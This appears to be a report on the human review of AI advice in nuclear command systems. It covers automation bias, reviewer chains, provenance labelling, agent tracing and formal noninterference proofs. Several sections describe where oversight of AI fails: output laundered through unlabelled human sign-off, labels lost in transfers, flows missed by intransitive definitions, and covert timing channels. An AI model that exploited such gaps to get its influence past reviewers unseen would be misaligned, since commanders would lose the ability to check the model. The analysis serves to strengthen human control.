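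People can also reject a machine's output when it is right. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Petrov's success therefore does not justify encouraging officers to overrule machines in general. It is also a single case, famous because he was right, so it does not show how often officers catch false alarms.

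### When review works

A reviewer's signature is evidence that an output is right only if the reviewer is more likely to sign a right output than a wrong one. To reject more wrong outputs without also rejecting more right ones, the reviewer needs *independent evidence* that differs between the two, such as a radar reading that bypasses the model or knowledge of how an enemy would attack. A reviewer who sees only the model's sentence can judge whether it is plausible, but will approve a plausible mistake.

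The reviewer also needs *time* to compare this evidence with the output, and *knowledge of the source* to judge which mistakes are likely and whether the other evidence is independent. An analyst who does not know that a model wrote a database entry may use that entry to confirm the same model's latest report. The reviewer also needs *freedom to disagree*, because private doubt changes nothing if the rules or a superior require approval.

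Independent evidence can sometimes expose a mistake even if the reviewer does not know who or what made it. For more subtle mistakes, all four conditions may be necessary. If each condition is present 80% of the time, and they occur independently, all four are present in

0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of cases.

The experiment with imaginary North Korean crises shows that even this may not be enough. Its participants had the evidence, knew that an AI had produced the advice and were free to reject it. The time limit may have hurt their judgment, but the group whose AI had once failed faced the same limit and rarely followed the bad recommendation. Seeing the AI fail seems to have given that group a reason to use the evidence.

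### Several reviewers in a row

A nuclear warning or assessment usually passes through several people. If three reviewers each stop half of all wrong outputs, and each finds mistakes independently, only

0.5³ = 12.5%

of the wrong outputs get through. But suppose all three compare the output with the same database. The later reviewers then miss the same mistakes as the first, and 50% get through.

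Three signatures can give a reader much more confidence in a finding than the review justifies. If each reviewer approves every right finding and independently stops half of the wrong ones, each review doubles the odds that an approved finding is right. One review would then raise a 60% probability to 75%, and three would raise it to 92%. If the later reviewers add no independent check, the probability stays at 75%.

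The launcher crisis shows how each condition can weaken as an assessment moves up the chain.

| Condition | The analyst | The commander | The president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Can examine the satellite photographs | Has the analyst's text | Hears a spoken summary |
| Time | Two hours | A few minutes | Part of a ten-minute decision |
| Knowledge of the source | Knows that a model wrote the line | Sees the analyst's name | Hears that analysts agree |
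| Freedom to disagree | Can delete a line | Must overrule a specialist | Must overrule the whole staff |

The president still has the greatest formal power to refuse, but may find it harder to refuse than the analyst does because every earlier approval seems like a reason to accept the advice. Lushenko cites research suggesting that people sometimes trust AI because they have seen how others interact with it. An officer who sees colleagues accept a system's output every day may take this as proof that someone has checked the output.

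Reviewers may also check less carefully because they expect others to catch mistakes. Suppose three people who would each catch half of the wrong outputs when working alone catch only 20% when they share the task. Even if they work independently, the proportion that gets through is

0.8³ ≈ 51%.

Three relaxed reviewers would then do slightly worse than one careful reviewer. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which holding people accountable reduced automation bias. It also notes that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance. A nuclear crisis would involve both. Accountability would help most if each reviewer had to answer for a specific check, such as comparing a line with the original photographs, instead of for the whole document.

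The experiments described above tested people one at a time, so the losses in a chain are predicted, not measured. A second reviewer who brings different evidence can help a great deal. In June 1980, officers exposed a false warning partly by comparing displays that had received data by separate routes. Having a third person approve the same summary would not have provided that comparison.

### Responsibility without control

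Messmer warns that operators may lack the time or information to challenge a wrong machine decision. If an armed force still treats the operator's approval as the decisive safeguard, it assigns blame to someone who had little practical control over the decision.

CIGI's *AI at War* connects the 20-second approvals reported from Gaza with Lavender, an Israeli system that identified around 37,000 people as suspected militants and had a reported error rate of 10%. If those figures were accurate and the error rate applied across the whole group, about 3,700 of the identifications were wrong. A reviewer with 20 seconds could confirm that a file looked complete, but would have little chance to investigate the person's identity.

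The 20-second figure is disputed. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted. If so, the commanders who set those levels had more influence over the number of mistakes than an officer who approved a single name. Lowering the threshold from 90% to 80% confidence could add thousands of names before an officer reviewed any of them.

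Kahn and colleagues argue that if senior officers write standing orders that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with those officers and not with an operator's automation bias. Better operator training would not correct it.

Fear of blame can also reduce a reviewer's freedom. Suppose an officer expects 5 units of blame for passing on a false alarm and 100 for dismissing a real attack. To minimise expected blame, the officer should dismiss an alarm only if its probability of being real is below

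5 / (5 + 100) ≈ 4.8%.

At a 10% probability that the alarm was real, the officer would pass it on while believing it was probably false. This may be the right choice if the next person knows about that doubt and has better evidence. If the next person learns only that the duty officer forwarded the warning, they may mistake the officer's self-protection for agreement with it. The Soviet reprimand of Petrov, whose judgement had been correct, could have taught other officers to report the next alarm.

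Approval from higher authorities can spread blame for a decision without improving the information behind it. Lushenko found that officers who favoured congressional approval of military AI trusted the technology more, although the statistical evidence was weak. He suggests that political approval may help shield commanders when mistakes happen. Officers could reasonably welcome a clear legal mandate, but it would not make a particular machine assessment more accurate.

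People can lose control gradually even if their formal powers stay the same. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* warns that users may become dependent on machines for gathering, storing and handling information. An analyst who has not interpreted satellite images unaided for several years may still have the right to overrule a model, but may no longer be able to tell when it is wrong. A staff could detect this loss by regularly giving analysts unlabelled images and comparing their answers with known results. The tests would have to include images the model got wrong, since otherwise an analyst who copied the model would appear competent.

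## Provenance records in military information systems

A commander who sees only an analyst's name on an assessment has no reason to allow for the mistakes models tend to make. A provenance record could show that a model was involved, because it records where a piece of information came from and what people and programs did to it. Most labels on military and intelligence documents show how secret a document is, and very few show whether a model helped produce it.

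### The graph behind a slide

PROV is a general format for recording provenance from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* describes the format's three main building blocks. An *entity* is a thing, such as a photograph, a sentence or a file. An *activity* is something that happens over a period and uses or produces entities, such as writing a report. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program that is responsible for an entity or activity. According to Dublin Core, which maintains standards for describing documents, W3C published the format in 2013 and kept its core vocabulary neutral so that specialists can add terms for their own field.

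In the invented crisis over nine missile launchers, a PROV record of one warning item might contain the following.

| Entity | Activity that produced it | What the activity used | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Satellite pass | Nothing earlier in the record | Satellite operators |
| Model's line, "consistent with dispersal before launch" | Image comparison | Photograph, earlier photographs, database entry on the garrison, version 3 of the model | Imagery program and the office that runs it |
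| Assessment | Analysis | Photograph, model's line | Analyst |
| Slide | Briefing preparation | Assessment | Staff officer |

To find the slide's origins, software follows the links backwards:

slide ← assessment ← {photograph, model's line}

model's line ← {photograph, earlier photographs, database entry, model version 3}.

The photograph appears twice, so a reader can see that the analyst's view and the model's line are not independent evidence. If engineers discover that version 3 mistakes exercises for dispersals, they can also follow the links forward from that version to every assessment and slide that depends on it, so that staff can recheck them.

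If the analyst's software fails to record that she used the model's line, the graph runs from the slide to the assessment to the photograph. In a provenance record, laundering is a missing link of this kind, and the graph looks the same as one for work done without a model.

Even a complete provenance graph doesn't establish influence in the strict sense. *The PROV Data Model*, in the prov documentation, quotes W3C's definition of provenance, which includes whatever was involved in "influencing" a piece of data. But a link from the assessment to the model's line shows only informational coupling, since the analyst may have read the line and reached the same conclusion she would have reached without it.

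### What existing labels record

Security markings, the most familiar labels, show who may read a text. American classified documents carry one for the whole document and one for each paragraph. They also have a "derived from" line, which names the document or guide that justifies the secrecy. It does not identify the source of the facts, though its name suggests that it does.

NATO has two standards for machine-readable labels. STANAG 4774 defines the format of a confidentiality label, with fields for the security policy, the classification and categories such as the countries that may receive the data. STANAG 4778 defines how to attach a label to data. The label can sit inside the file, in a wrapper around it or in a separate file that points to it, and a digital signature can reveal whether anyone has altered the label or the data. Neither standard has a dedicated field for a model's involvement,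 but 4778 can attach other kinds of metadata. NATO members could therefore use it to attach provenance records if they agreed on what those records should contain.

The US Defense Department's 2020 data strategy comes closer in its aims, calling for metadata on data's lineage and pedigree to stay with the data throughout its life. This goal applies to the whole department, and the strategy does not specify a label for model output.

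American intelligence agencies have much more detailed rules. Intelligence Community Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered endnote for every source on which a judgement, estimate or confidence level depends. The endnote gives the source's originator, an identifier, the title, the date, the page and several security markings. It also describes the source's quality, unless the main text already does.

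None of these fields is meant to record that a model produced or altered the source. The originator field, which seems the natural place, normally names the agency or office that published an intelligence report. The description of quality could mention a model, but analysts must take that description from the source document and explain any substantial change, so if the first document leaves the model out, later ones probably will too. ODNI also allows a note on an analytic technique, but only for supplementary material that does not support a specific judgement.

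A newer standard covers part of this gap. Federal News Network reports that ODNI set rules in December 2024 for citing public and commercial data, including AI-powered services. According to Pangea Research, the standard includes instructions for documenting analysts' use of an AI tool, which the older directives did not. Because the standard is about open-source and commercial information, it would probably apply to a model that reads purchased satellite photographs, but not to one that reads the government's own classified images.

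The broadest rule is in ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive signed three days before President Biden left office. If an agency's AI "produced or substantially influenced" data, the agency must tell recipients, for example with a watermark. The 2024 Framework required a warning only for analysis based solely on AI. In the launcher crisis, the newer wording could cover the analyst's assessment as well as the model's line, but only if the line "substantially" influenced the assessment, and the directive provides no test for that.

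Agencies may also leave out the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. The directive applies only to intelligence agencies, so it probably doesn't cover a slide that a commander's planning staff makes from the agencies' work.

It is uncertain whether the directive is still in force. The Trump administration at first kept it, with technical amendments, but ODNI had written it partly to carry out Biden's memorandum on AI, which Trump later rescinded. The directive's legal authority comes from statutes and an older executive order, so it did not necessarily lapse with the memorandum.

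### Where labels drop off

A label has to survive every step between its author and the final reader. If each step preserves it 95% of the time, and an item passes through ten steps, the chance that it arrives is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

Provenance records are commonly lost when files are converted between formats. A program can copy a field only if the new format has a place for it, and a screenshot keeps only what was visible on the screen. A signature depends on the exact contents of a file, so shrinking a photograph breaks its signature even if the picture looks the same. The receiving system must then reject the photograph, accept it without proof, or rely on a new signature, which shows who converted the file but not whether the original label was correct.

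Transfers between classification levels remove some information deliberately. ODNI requires agencies to delete sourcing from products they release to the public, and to modify it or, if necessary, delete it in other downgraded copies. One type of identifier is unclassified and can remain when the rest is deleted. A reader on the less secret network then knows that a source exists but cannot open it to check whether a model wrote it. Many reports include a *tearline*, a less sensitive version that more people may read. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) calls for tearlines at the lowest classification that still protects sources and methods. The sourcing directive puts the report's endnotes above the tearline, so people who receive only the tearline version may never see them.

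When an officer copies a sentence into a slide, the original file's metadata usually isn't copied with it. The officer will add a new security marking because the rules require one. Unless an equally strict rule requires the officer to record any AI model's role, readers will see the sentence's classification but not what produced it.

Speech carries no metadata, so a briefer with thirty seconds would have to use a few of them to say that a model contributed. If an analytic product cites a phone call, a chat or a briefing, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. The record can help an investigator later, but not the person listening at the time.

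In a crisis, even a written assessment can circulate without full sourcing. If an agency cannot include the sourcing in time, ODNI lets it release the assessment and reissue a complete version within 30 days. The exception is reasonable, since a late warning may be useless. But leaders facing a suspected missile attack could have to decide within half an hour of launch, and the complete version could arrive weeks after they needed to know the source.

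### Lineage through a query and through training

Training a model on labelled data causes a deeper loss, which is easiest to see beside a database query. Suppose a planner asks a database for all missile storage sites in a region. One depot appears in the results because of three records: a model's entry *m*, an analyst's separate entry *a* and a location record *r*. Database researchers can write the depot's lineage as

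(*m* + *a*) × *r*,

where + means that either record is enough and × means that both are necessary. Each record counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and the depot appears if the result is above 0. Removing the model's entry gives (0 + 1) × 1 = 1, so the depot stays on the list. If the analyst had written no entry, removing the model's would give 0 and the depot would disappear. The formula therefore gives both the origins of the result and the effect of removing any one of them.

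A model's *weights*, the numbers that it learns in training, have no such formula. In a simple form of training, each example changes the weights a little:

*θ*(new) = *θ*(old) − *η* × *g*(example, *θ*(old)).

Here *θ* stands for all the weights, *η* is the step size, and *g* gives the direction in which the error on that example grows fastest. Because *g* depends on the old weights, each change depends on every example that came before it. By the end of training, a full lineage for any answer would list almost the entire training set. The list would be correct, but it would not help an officer decide what to check.

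To measure whether one document affected a model's answers, engineers could retrain the model without it and compare the results. If there were a million documents and each training run took an hour, testing them one after another would take about 114 years. The results could still mislead, because if fifty documents repeated the same mistake, removing any one of them might change nothing, even though together they caused the error. Other methods approximate the effect without retraining, but they are less reliable for large networks.

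Under ODNI's rule, if a model could reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its outputs normally take the highest classification and strictest markings of all that data. Overmarking makes sharing harder, but it protects the secrets. The same approach would work badly for provenance. If every output were marked for every AI-written document in the training data, all outputs would have the same marks, and readers could not use them to tell a doubtful line from a sound one.

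Engineers can avoid part of the problem by keeping changeable facts, such as the contents of a depot, outside the model's weights. The model retrieves the relevant documents when someone asks a question, and the software logs them. The log lists exactly what the model received, but it does not show which documents shaped the answer or whether the model relied instead on something it learned in training.

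### What Congress asked for

Section 6602 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) is the main recent law on how US intelligence agencies manage their AI. It requires the head of each agency to track and evaluate the performance of AI systems, including their transparency and accountability. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says the section requires documentation of data provenance, but the enacted text does not mention provenance.

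The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence negotiated the *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* with its House counterpart. The statement gives the committees' view that agencies should document the provenance of the data used to train, fine-tune or operate an AI system, "to the extent information is readily available". This condition could exempt a great deal of data, since companies may not disclose what they trained a commercial model on.

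The documentation would help an agency judge what a model had learned from, but would not show which assessments later used the model's output. An agency that fully followed the committees' advice could still be unable to trace the line in the launcher crisis. In *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, Toh (2025) calls the act's framework for intelligence agencies "threadbare" compared with Biden's guidance. He warns that it could become a box-checking exercise unless agencies turn its general criteria into concrete specifications.

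ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 7510* describes a requirement for the Director of National Intelligence to brief Congress on whether existing directives gave enough guidance on AI in intelligence products. More rules may follow, as the fiscal 2027 intelligence bill has passed in committee with measures on the transparency of AI use, including in decisions that could have lethal consequences, according to the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*.

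### Tracing what an AI agent did

Provenance becomes harder to record when an AI system carries out many steps by itself. An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model plans a task, searches for documents, uses other software and saves notes for later. If an officer asks an agent to explain the launchers' movements, the answer may depend on dozens of searches and on a note it saved in a previous week.

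Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on recording such behaviour and distinguished two kinds of record. *Execution provenance* records everything that happened in a run and how the steps affected each other. *Evidence tracing* records which material supports or contradicts each claim.

An agent needs both an evidence record and an execution record. For example, an agent might find an old note in its memory that wrongly says the spring exercise has been cancelled, and so search for signs of an attack. It then reports a possible dispersal, citing only satellite photographs. The evidence record would show the genuine photographs but omit the note that started the search. The execution record would include the note and could link to the photographs, but that link would not show that the photographs justify the conclusion.

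The survey found that few existing tools both provide detailed provenance and support several uses, such as checking claims and investigating failures. None of the benchmarks it catalogued tested a complete provenance chain, so there was no standard measure of how much a tracing system misses. The researchers expanded their collection from fifteen chosen works and had no independent second reviewer, so their results may not hold for the whole field, let alone for classified systems.

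Wang, Zhang and colleagues also found little reporting of records that reveal tampering. A common technique for this gives each record a digital fingerprint that includes the previous one:

*h*ₙ = *H*(record *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁),

where *H* is a function that produces a completely different fingerprint if its input changes even slightly. If someone alters record 3, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. An inspector with a trusted copy of the latest fingerprint can then detect the change. But the technique cannot show that record 3 was accurate in the first place, or that the software recorded every step.

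### Volume, secrecy and false confidence

Detailed provenance quickly becomes too large for anyone to read. If an assessment uses ten sources, each of those uses ten more and the pattern continues, the fourth generation alone contains

10⁴ = 10,000 items.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) tells analysts to avoid exhaustive source lists. Computers can store and search a full provenance record, but a president with ten minutes needs short answers to questions such as whether an AI model contributed and whether anyone compared its output with the original photographs. Staff would have to prepare those answers from the full record before the briefing.

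A full record is also valuable to spies. It could show which satellite photographed a garrison, when it did so, and which details the imagery program can recognise. An adversary could use this to hide its launchers better. A notice that a model contributed reveals much less, though it can still show that an agency has a certain capability. Agencies therefore have good reasons to restrict the full record, and the exceptions in ODNI's AI directive reflect those reasons. But a commander without access must trust someone else to check the record.

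Incomplete labelling can make readers too confident about unlabelled documents. A commander who might have asked about every assessment before the agency introduced labels could now take the unlabelled ones for purely human work. Suppose a model contributed to 300 of 1,000 assessments. If labels reach the commander for 90% of these, that assumption would be wrong for 30 of the 730 unlabelled assessments, or 4%. If labels reach the commander for only half, it would be wrong for 150 of 850, or 18%.

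A complete record can also mislead, because it shows where a claim came from, not whether it is true. A perfect history of the database entry on the school in Minab would not have corrected the error in it, although the entry's date might have prompted someone to check.

Designers could reduce the risk from missing labels by giving the field three values: a model contributed, no model contributed, or unknown. Any document without a value would count as unknown, including everything written before the system existed. Staff could also send test items of known origin through the whole chain, from database to slide, and count how many arrived with the right label. Commanders could use that count to decide whether to trust a missing label.

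## Noninterference: what formal isolation proves

A mathematical proof about a system can sometimes establish that no AI model contributed to an assessment, which a missing label cannot do. *Noninterference* is the formal property that nothing one component does changes what another component observes. If engineers prove it for an AI system and a decision, they rule out any influence of the AI on the decision, whether or not anyone kept records. The property fails once a person reads the AI's output and acts on it, so computer scientists have developed weaker versions that permit some influence under stated conditions.

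### Deleting one component's actions

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference in 1982. By their definition, an AI system does not interfere with a warning display if, for every history of the whole system, the display shows the same thing when the system is run again from the start with everything the AI did deleted.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, writes this definition for a machine that moves from state to state. The machine starts in state *s*₀ and performs a sequence of actions *α*. Each action belongs to a *domain*, such as a user or a program, and a policy lists which domains may affect which others. The function purge(*α*, *v*) deletes from *α* every action by a domain that may not affect domain *v*. The machine satisfies the policy if, for every sequence *α* and every action *a* by *v*,

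output(run(*s*₀, *α*), *a*) = output(run(*s*₀, purge(*α*, *v*)), *a*),

where run(*s*₀, *α*) is the state that the machine reaches after *α*. Rushby treats *a* as an experiment. The domain *v* does something, such as refreshing a screen, and looks for any trace of the deleted actions.

The definition implies that the AI has no influence. If two histories differ only in what the AI wrote, deleting the AI's actions from both leaves the same sequence, so the display must show the same thing in both. This holds for every pair of AI outputs and every situation in the mathematical model. The definition also covers influence through silence. If a commander relaxes because no alarm has sounded, adding an alarm would change what he does, so the system fails the test.

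Nobody can run every history. A machine with five possible actions has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, histories of exactly ten steps. Engineers instead prove three facts about single steps:

- If two states look the same to the display, it gives the same output in both.
- If two states look the same to the display, they still look the same to it after any one action performed in both.
- An action by a domain that may not affect the display never changes how the state looks to it.

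Goguen and Meseguer's *unwinding theorem*, which Rushby proves in his own notation, extends these facts to histories of any length. The proof goes through the full history and the purged one side by side. Deleting a forbidden action makes no visible difference, and a permitted action keeps the two states looking the same, so the display gives the same output at the end of both histories.

### Trust instead of secrecy

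Noninterference first became useful for protecting military secrets, where the aim is to stop a domain with secret data from affecting what an uncleared user sees. Advisory AI raises a question of *integrity*, meaning how far people can trust information. In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba turned the secrecy rules around to protect integrity. Cecchetti, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Security for Reentrant Applications*, state the rule simply: less trusted information must not influence more trusted information. In symbols, *x* may influence *y* only if

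trust(*x*) ≥ trust(*y*).

How secret information is does not determine how trustworthy it is. A model's reading of a satellite photograph, for example, may be top secret and still be wrong. If designers rank the AI's output as less trustworthy than the commander's assessment, Biba's rule forbids the output from affecting the assessment at all.

The rule covers implicit influence as well as copying. Suppose an analyst writes only what she sees in photographs, but looks at a garrison because the model flagged it. Her assessment contains none of the model's words, yet without the flag she would have written about a different site. Programming languages that enforce the rule catch such influence by assigning a trust level to each point in a program as well as each piece of data. If a program chooses between two branches based on an untrusted value, it may not write to a trusted variable in either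 branch.

### A machine with three parts

A small machine shows where the property fails. Its three domains are an AI system, an analyst and the software that sets an alert level. The AI's line and the analyst's assessment both start as "exercise". In action *w*, the AI changes its line to "dispersal". In action *h*, the analyst writes a new assessment. The software then reads the assessment and sets the alert to normal for "exercise" or raised for "dispersal". The policy lets the AI affect the analyst and the analyst affect the alert, but does not let the AI affect the alert.

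In one version of the machine, the analyst uses only photographs, and these show an exercise. In the other, she copies the AI's line.

| History | Alert if she uses photographs | Alert if she copies the line |
|---|---|---|
| *w*, then *h* | Normal | Raised |
| *h* alone, with *w* deleted | Normal | Normal |

With the photographs, noninterference holds because no path leads from the AI to the alert, so deleting the AI's action leaves the alert unchanged in this and every other history. Noninterference fails when she copies the line, because deleting the AI's action then changes the alert.

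The unwinding conditions show that the AI's influence gets through at the analyst's step, even though the AI wrote the words. The AI's own action does not change the assessment, so the alert software cannot detect it. The software also cannot distinguish two states with the same assessment but different AI lines until the analyst copies the line into the assessment.

### Allowing influence only through a person

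Designers who want people to use the AI's advice need a policy that lets the AI affect the alert only through the analyst. An ordinary *transitive* policy can't express this, because if it lets the AI affect the analyst and the analyst affect the alert, it also lets the AI affect the alert directly. An *intransitive* policy allows both steps without allowing that direct effect.

Rushby's standard example is a device that encrypts messages. Messages enter as plain text on one side, called Red, and leave for the network on the other, called Black. The body of each message must pass through an encryption unit, while the address goes through a bypass so that the network can read it. The policy allows Red to affect Black only through the encryption unit and the bypass.

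Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt to define such policies was incorrect. Rushby adopts Haigh and Young's definition, which he considers the first satisfactory one. Their definition changes what the purge deletes. In the three-part machine, the purge deletes only AI actions that come after the analyst's last action, because she could have passed on any earlier ones.

The purge now deletes nothing from the history *w*, *h*, so both sides of the equation are the same history. The alert is raised on both, and the property holds even though the analyst copied the advice word for word. The purge does delete *w* from the history *h*, *w*, but the alert is normal with or without *w* because the analyst wrote her assessment before the AI changed its line.

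A system can still fail the new definition. If an engineer connected the alert software directly to the AI's line, the alert would be raised after *h*, *w* but normal after *h* alone. Attempting an intransitive proof would therefore expose a hidden connection around the analyst, which is a substantial safeguard. For an AI system and a launch circuit, a successful proof would be much stronger evidence that no control link exists than an official assurance would be.

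The proof does not measure how much influence passes through the permitted route. Suppose one analyst copies every line from the AI and another copies only 1 in 100, after careful checks. If the alert always follows the assessment, changing the AI's line changes the alert in every case for the first analyst and in 1% of cases for the second, but both satisfy the same policy. Rushby makes the equivalent point about his encryption device in a footnote: "It is a separate problem to specify what those components must do." An encryption unit that forwarded the plain text unchanged would still be the only route for the message body.

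### Endorsement and the attacker's impact

Languages that enforce Biba's rule usually allow endorsement as an exception, so that a program can raise information to a higher trust level. A program might write

*t* := endorse(*u*),

where *u* is an untrusted value and *t* is a trusted variable. A human sign-off looks like the same step. Whether it really is depends on the conditions that researchers attach to endorsement.

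*Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) describes an untrusted party's influence in terms of *attacker impact*, the set of all attacks that would leave the same record of changes to trusted variables. Here the "attacker" is the AI system, whether malicious or mistaken, and each output it could give is an attack.

Suppose the AI reports a whole-number probability of attack from 1 to 100. If the trusted assessment ignores the number, all 100 outputs have the same effect and belong to one set. If the assessment becomes "high" above 60, one set contains the 40 outputs that produce "high" and another contains the 60 that do not. If the assessment copies the number, each output has a different effect and forms its own set. The AI has more power when the set is smaller, because fewer other outputs would have led to the same result.

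Askarov and Myers then define a condition for integrity: every attack must lead to the same next change to a trusted variable, unless the program never reaches that change. To allow for endorsement, they exclude as "irrelevant" any attack that would have led to a different endorsed value. In the copying example, endorsing the number 70 makes the other 99 outputs irrelevant. With only one output left to consider, the program passes even though the AI chose the number. This is close to a formal description of laundering, except that the endorsement is explicit in the program.

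The condition restricts *when* endorsement may happen. The programs in the table come from Askarov and Myers, and the comparisons with an analyst's work are illustrations.

| Program | A similar office practice | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| *t* := *u* | Software inserts the model's figure into an assessment | No |
| *t* := endorse(*u*) | An analyst signs the figure | Yes |
| if *u*₁ then *t* := endorse(*u*₂) | An analyst signs only items that the model has flagged | No |
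| endorse(*u*) if *u* = *u′* | An analyst signs if the figure matches a database entry that the model also controls | No |

The two bottom rows describe common practices. Analysts often rely on software to choose what they review. Under this condition, a person or a fixed rule that the AI cannot affect would have to make that choice. Such a rule might send every hundredth finding for review, along with every finding about a nuclear site. The condition also forbids checking findings against evidence that the AI controls, unless someone endorses that evidence too.

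But the theory does not require the check to be good. In one of Askarov and Myers's examples, a service holds back new data until an embargo ends, and the requester supplies the time of the request. The program compares this time with its own clock before trusting it, so a requester cannot falsely claim that the embargo is over. Yet the formal rules would also accept a check that always succeeds. The cadets and civilians in experiments on advice varied widely in how often they followed wrong recommendations, and all of them could satisfy a rule that requires only a sign-off in a trusted context.

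The condition also does not cover *availability attacks*, in which the untrusted party stops the program before it acts. If an AI system stalled and the analyst's assessment never arrived, no trusted value would be wrong, but the missing assessment could matter as much as a false one to a president with ten minutes to decide.

### Transparent endorsement

Endorsement can also go wrong if the author of a message could not have known what was in it. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) gives the example of a sealed-bid auction. Bob cannot read Alice's secret bid, but he can send a program that submits "Alice's bid plus 1". If the auctioneer endorses the result as Bob's own bid, Bob always wins by the smallest possible margin.

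Their remedy is *transparent endorsement*, a rule that allows someone to endorse information only if its author could have read it. Bob could not read the number his program produced, so the auctioneer may not endorse it. Secrets that the author cannot read also may not affect whether the endorsement takes place.

Suppose a foreign government plants a false news article and a language model combines it with classified reports. The government has influenced the summary but cannot read it, so under the rule an analyst may not endorse the summary. The rule would seem easy to satisfy if the model were treated as the author, because a model normally has access to its own output. The analyst would have to check the article before the model mixed it with classified material. This principle is useful for designing a workflow, because examining one article is much easier than tracing its effect on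 a long summary.

The restriction on secrets fits human review less well. A good reviewer may compare the model's line with a radar reading that the model has no permission to see. If she signs only when the reading supports the line, a secret has affected whether she signs, which the rule forbids. Cecchetti and colleagues avoid this problem in their password checker by endorsing the guess before comparing it with the secret password. Endorsement there means only that the guess can be used in the comparison, not that it is correct. An analyst's signature normally means that she believes the content, so she signs after the comparison.

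They also prove that if two runs of a program written in their language differ only in an untrusted input, and a trusted observer can tell the runs apart, at least one run must contain an endorsement of data derived from untrusted sources. This would help investigators, who would know that some endorsement let the influence through. The guarantee covers only the program, however. If an analyst repeats a model's wording over the telephone, there is no endorsement for the software to find.

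### Flows that the definitions miss

Intransitive noninterference has a flaw that matters when several people stand between AI systems and a decision. Suppose two AI systems each report to a different analyst, and both analysts report to a commander. Each system issues a warning, and then each analyst files an assessment. Neither analyst can see the other's system, so they can't tell which warning came first, even by comparing notes. But a shared server numbers the warnings, and the commander's display shows them in that order, so the commander learns something the analysts could not have reported.

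The order of the warnings has reached the commander without passing through either analyst. Haigh and Young's definition permits this because an analyst acted after each warning, so the purge deletes neither. In *What, Indeed, Is Intransitive Noninterference?*, van der Meyden (2007) argues that the definition allows flows of information that do not fit the idea it was meant to express. *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge* (van der Meyden, 2008) describes a better standard: whatever the commander learns about the AI systems should be something that the people allowed to affect him would know if they combined their information.

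The flaw does limited damage to existing proofs. Van der Meyden proposed several stricter definitions and showed that Rushby's step-by-step conditions for intransitive policies exactly fit one of them. A system verified by Rushby's method therefore also meets that definition. The numbered warnings in the example would violate Rushby's conditions.

The comparison also cannot reveal the effect of anything an AI wrote before the starting state *s*₀, because the purge deletes only later actions. If a model wrote "missile storage" in a database last year and the proof begins this morning, the entry remains in both histories. Von Oheimb's *Information Flow Control Revisited* addresses a related concern by adding a property called *nonleakage*, because noninterference concerns only whether a component can observe another's actions. To apply either property to old AI entries, engineers would have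 to label them as untrusted parts of the starting state, which requires provenance records that databases often lack.

A proof can also miss *covert channels*, paths that carry information although nobody designed them to. For example, two programs sharing a processor may affect each other's speed. The formal definition compares outputs, so if engineers leave timing out of the outputs, a display that shows the right picture three seconds late counts as unchanged. In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (1992), Proctor and Neumann argued that such channels call for fundamental changes in the design of computers that handle several levels of secrecy.

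Covert channels probably matter less for advisory AI than for secrecy. A spy and an accomplice can agree that a slow response means "yes", but a commander has no reason to look for a message in how fast his screen updates. The danger is the delay itself, because if heavy use of the AI system slows the sensor display, an officer may have to decide before a second reading appears. Engineers could address this by giving each program fixed slices of processor time, whether or not it uses them, though this would waste some of the machine's capacity.

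### A verified kernel and its assumptions

The best-known system with a proof of this kind is seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. In 2013, Toby Murray, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that seL4 enforces a variant of intransitive noninterference. The proof covers the kernel's roughly 8,800 lines of C code, not just a simplified design.

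The proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and the small parts written in assembly language all work correctly, and that engineers have configured the kernel to permit only the intended connections. It does not cover timing channels. These conditions are demanding but specific, so an inspector can examine them one by one.

If the proof's assumptions held, an AI system and a warning display could share a computer running such a kernel, and the AI could not alter the display. This would protect the unfiltered sensor readings officers need to check a model's output. But the proof covers one kernel, which would be only a small part of any national NC3 system, and it cannot show that the AI's advice is correct. If the configuration allows the AI to send text to an analyst's terminal, the kernel will deliver false warnings as reliably as true ones.

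### Modelling the person in the middle

The analyst may also use both sides of a perfectly separated system. She reads the AI's summary at one terminal and types her assessment at another. The AI has influenced her assessment even though no information passed directly between the computers. Engineers must model her as part of the system if a proof is to cover this route.

A state machine has a fixed rule that gives the next state for each state and action, but nobody can write such a rule for a person. An analyst's next action depends on her memory, her training, how tired she is and what her colleagues have said. Investigators also cannot run the deletion test on her, because they cannot remove a summary from her memory and ask her to judge the same crisis again.

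Researchers can make broad assumptions about what people might pass on instead of predicting what they will. Finkbeiner, Seidl and colleagues (2017) use two such assumptions in *Verifying Security Policies in Multi-agent Workflows with Loops*. A "stubborn" person reveals nothing, while a "causal" person may reveal anything he or she has already received, but nothing else. With these assumptions, researchers can trace information that travels from B to C to A, even if A and B never communicate directly.

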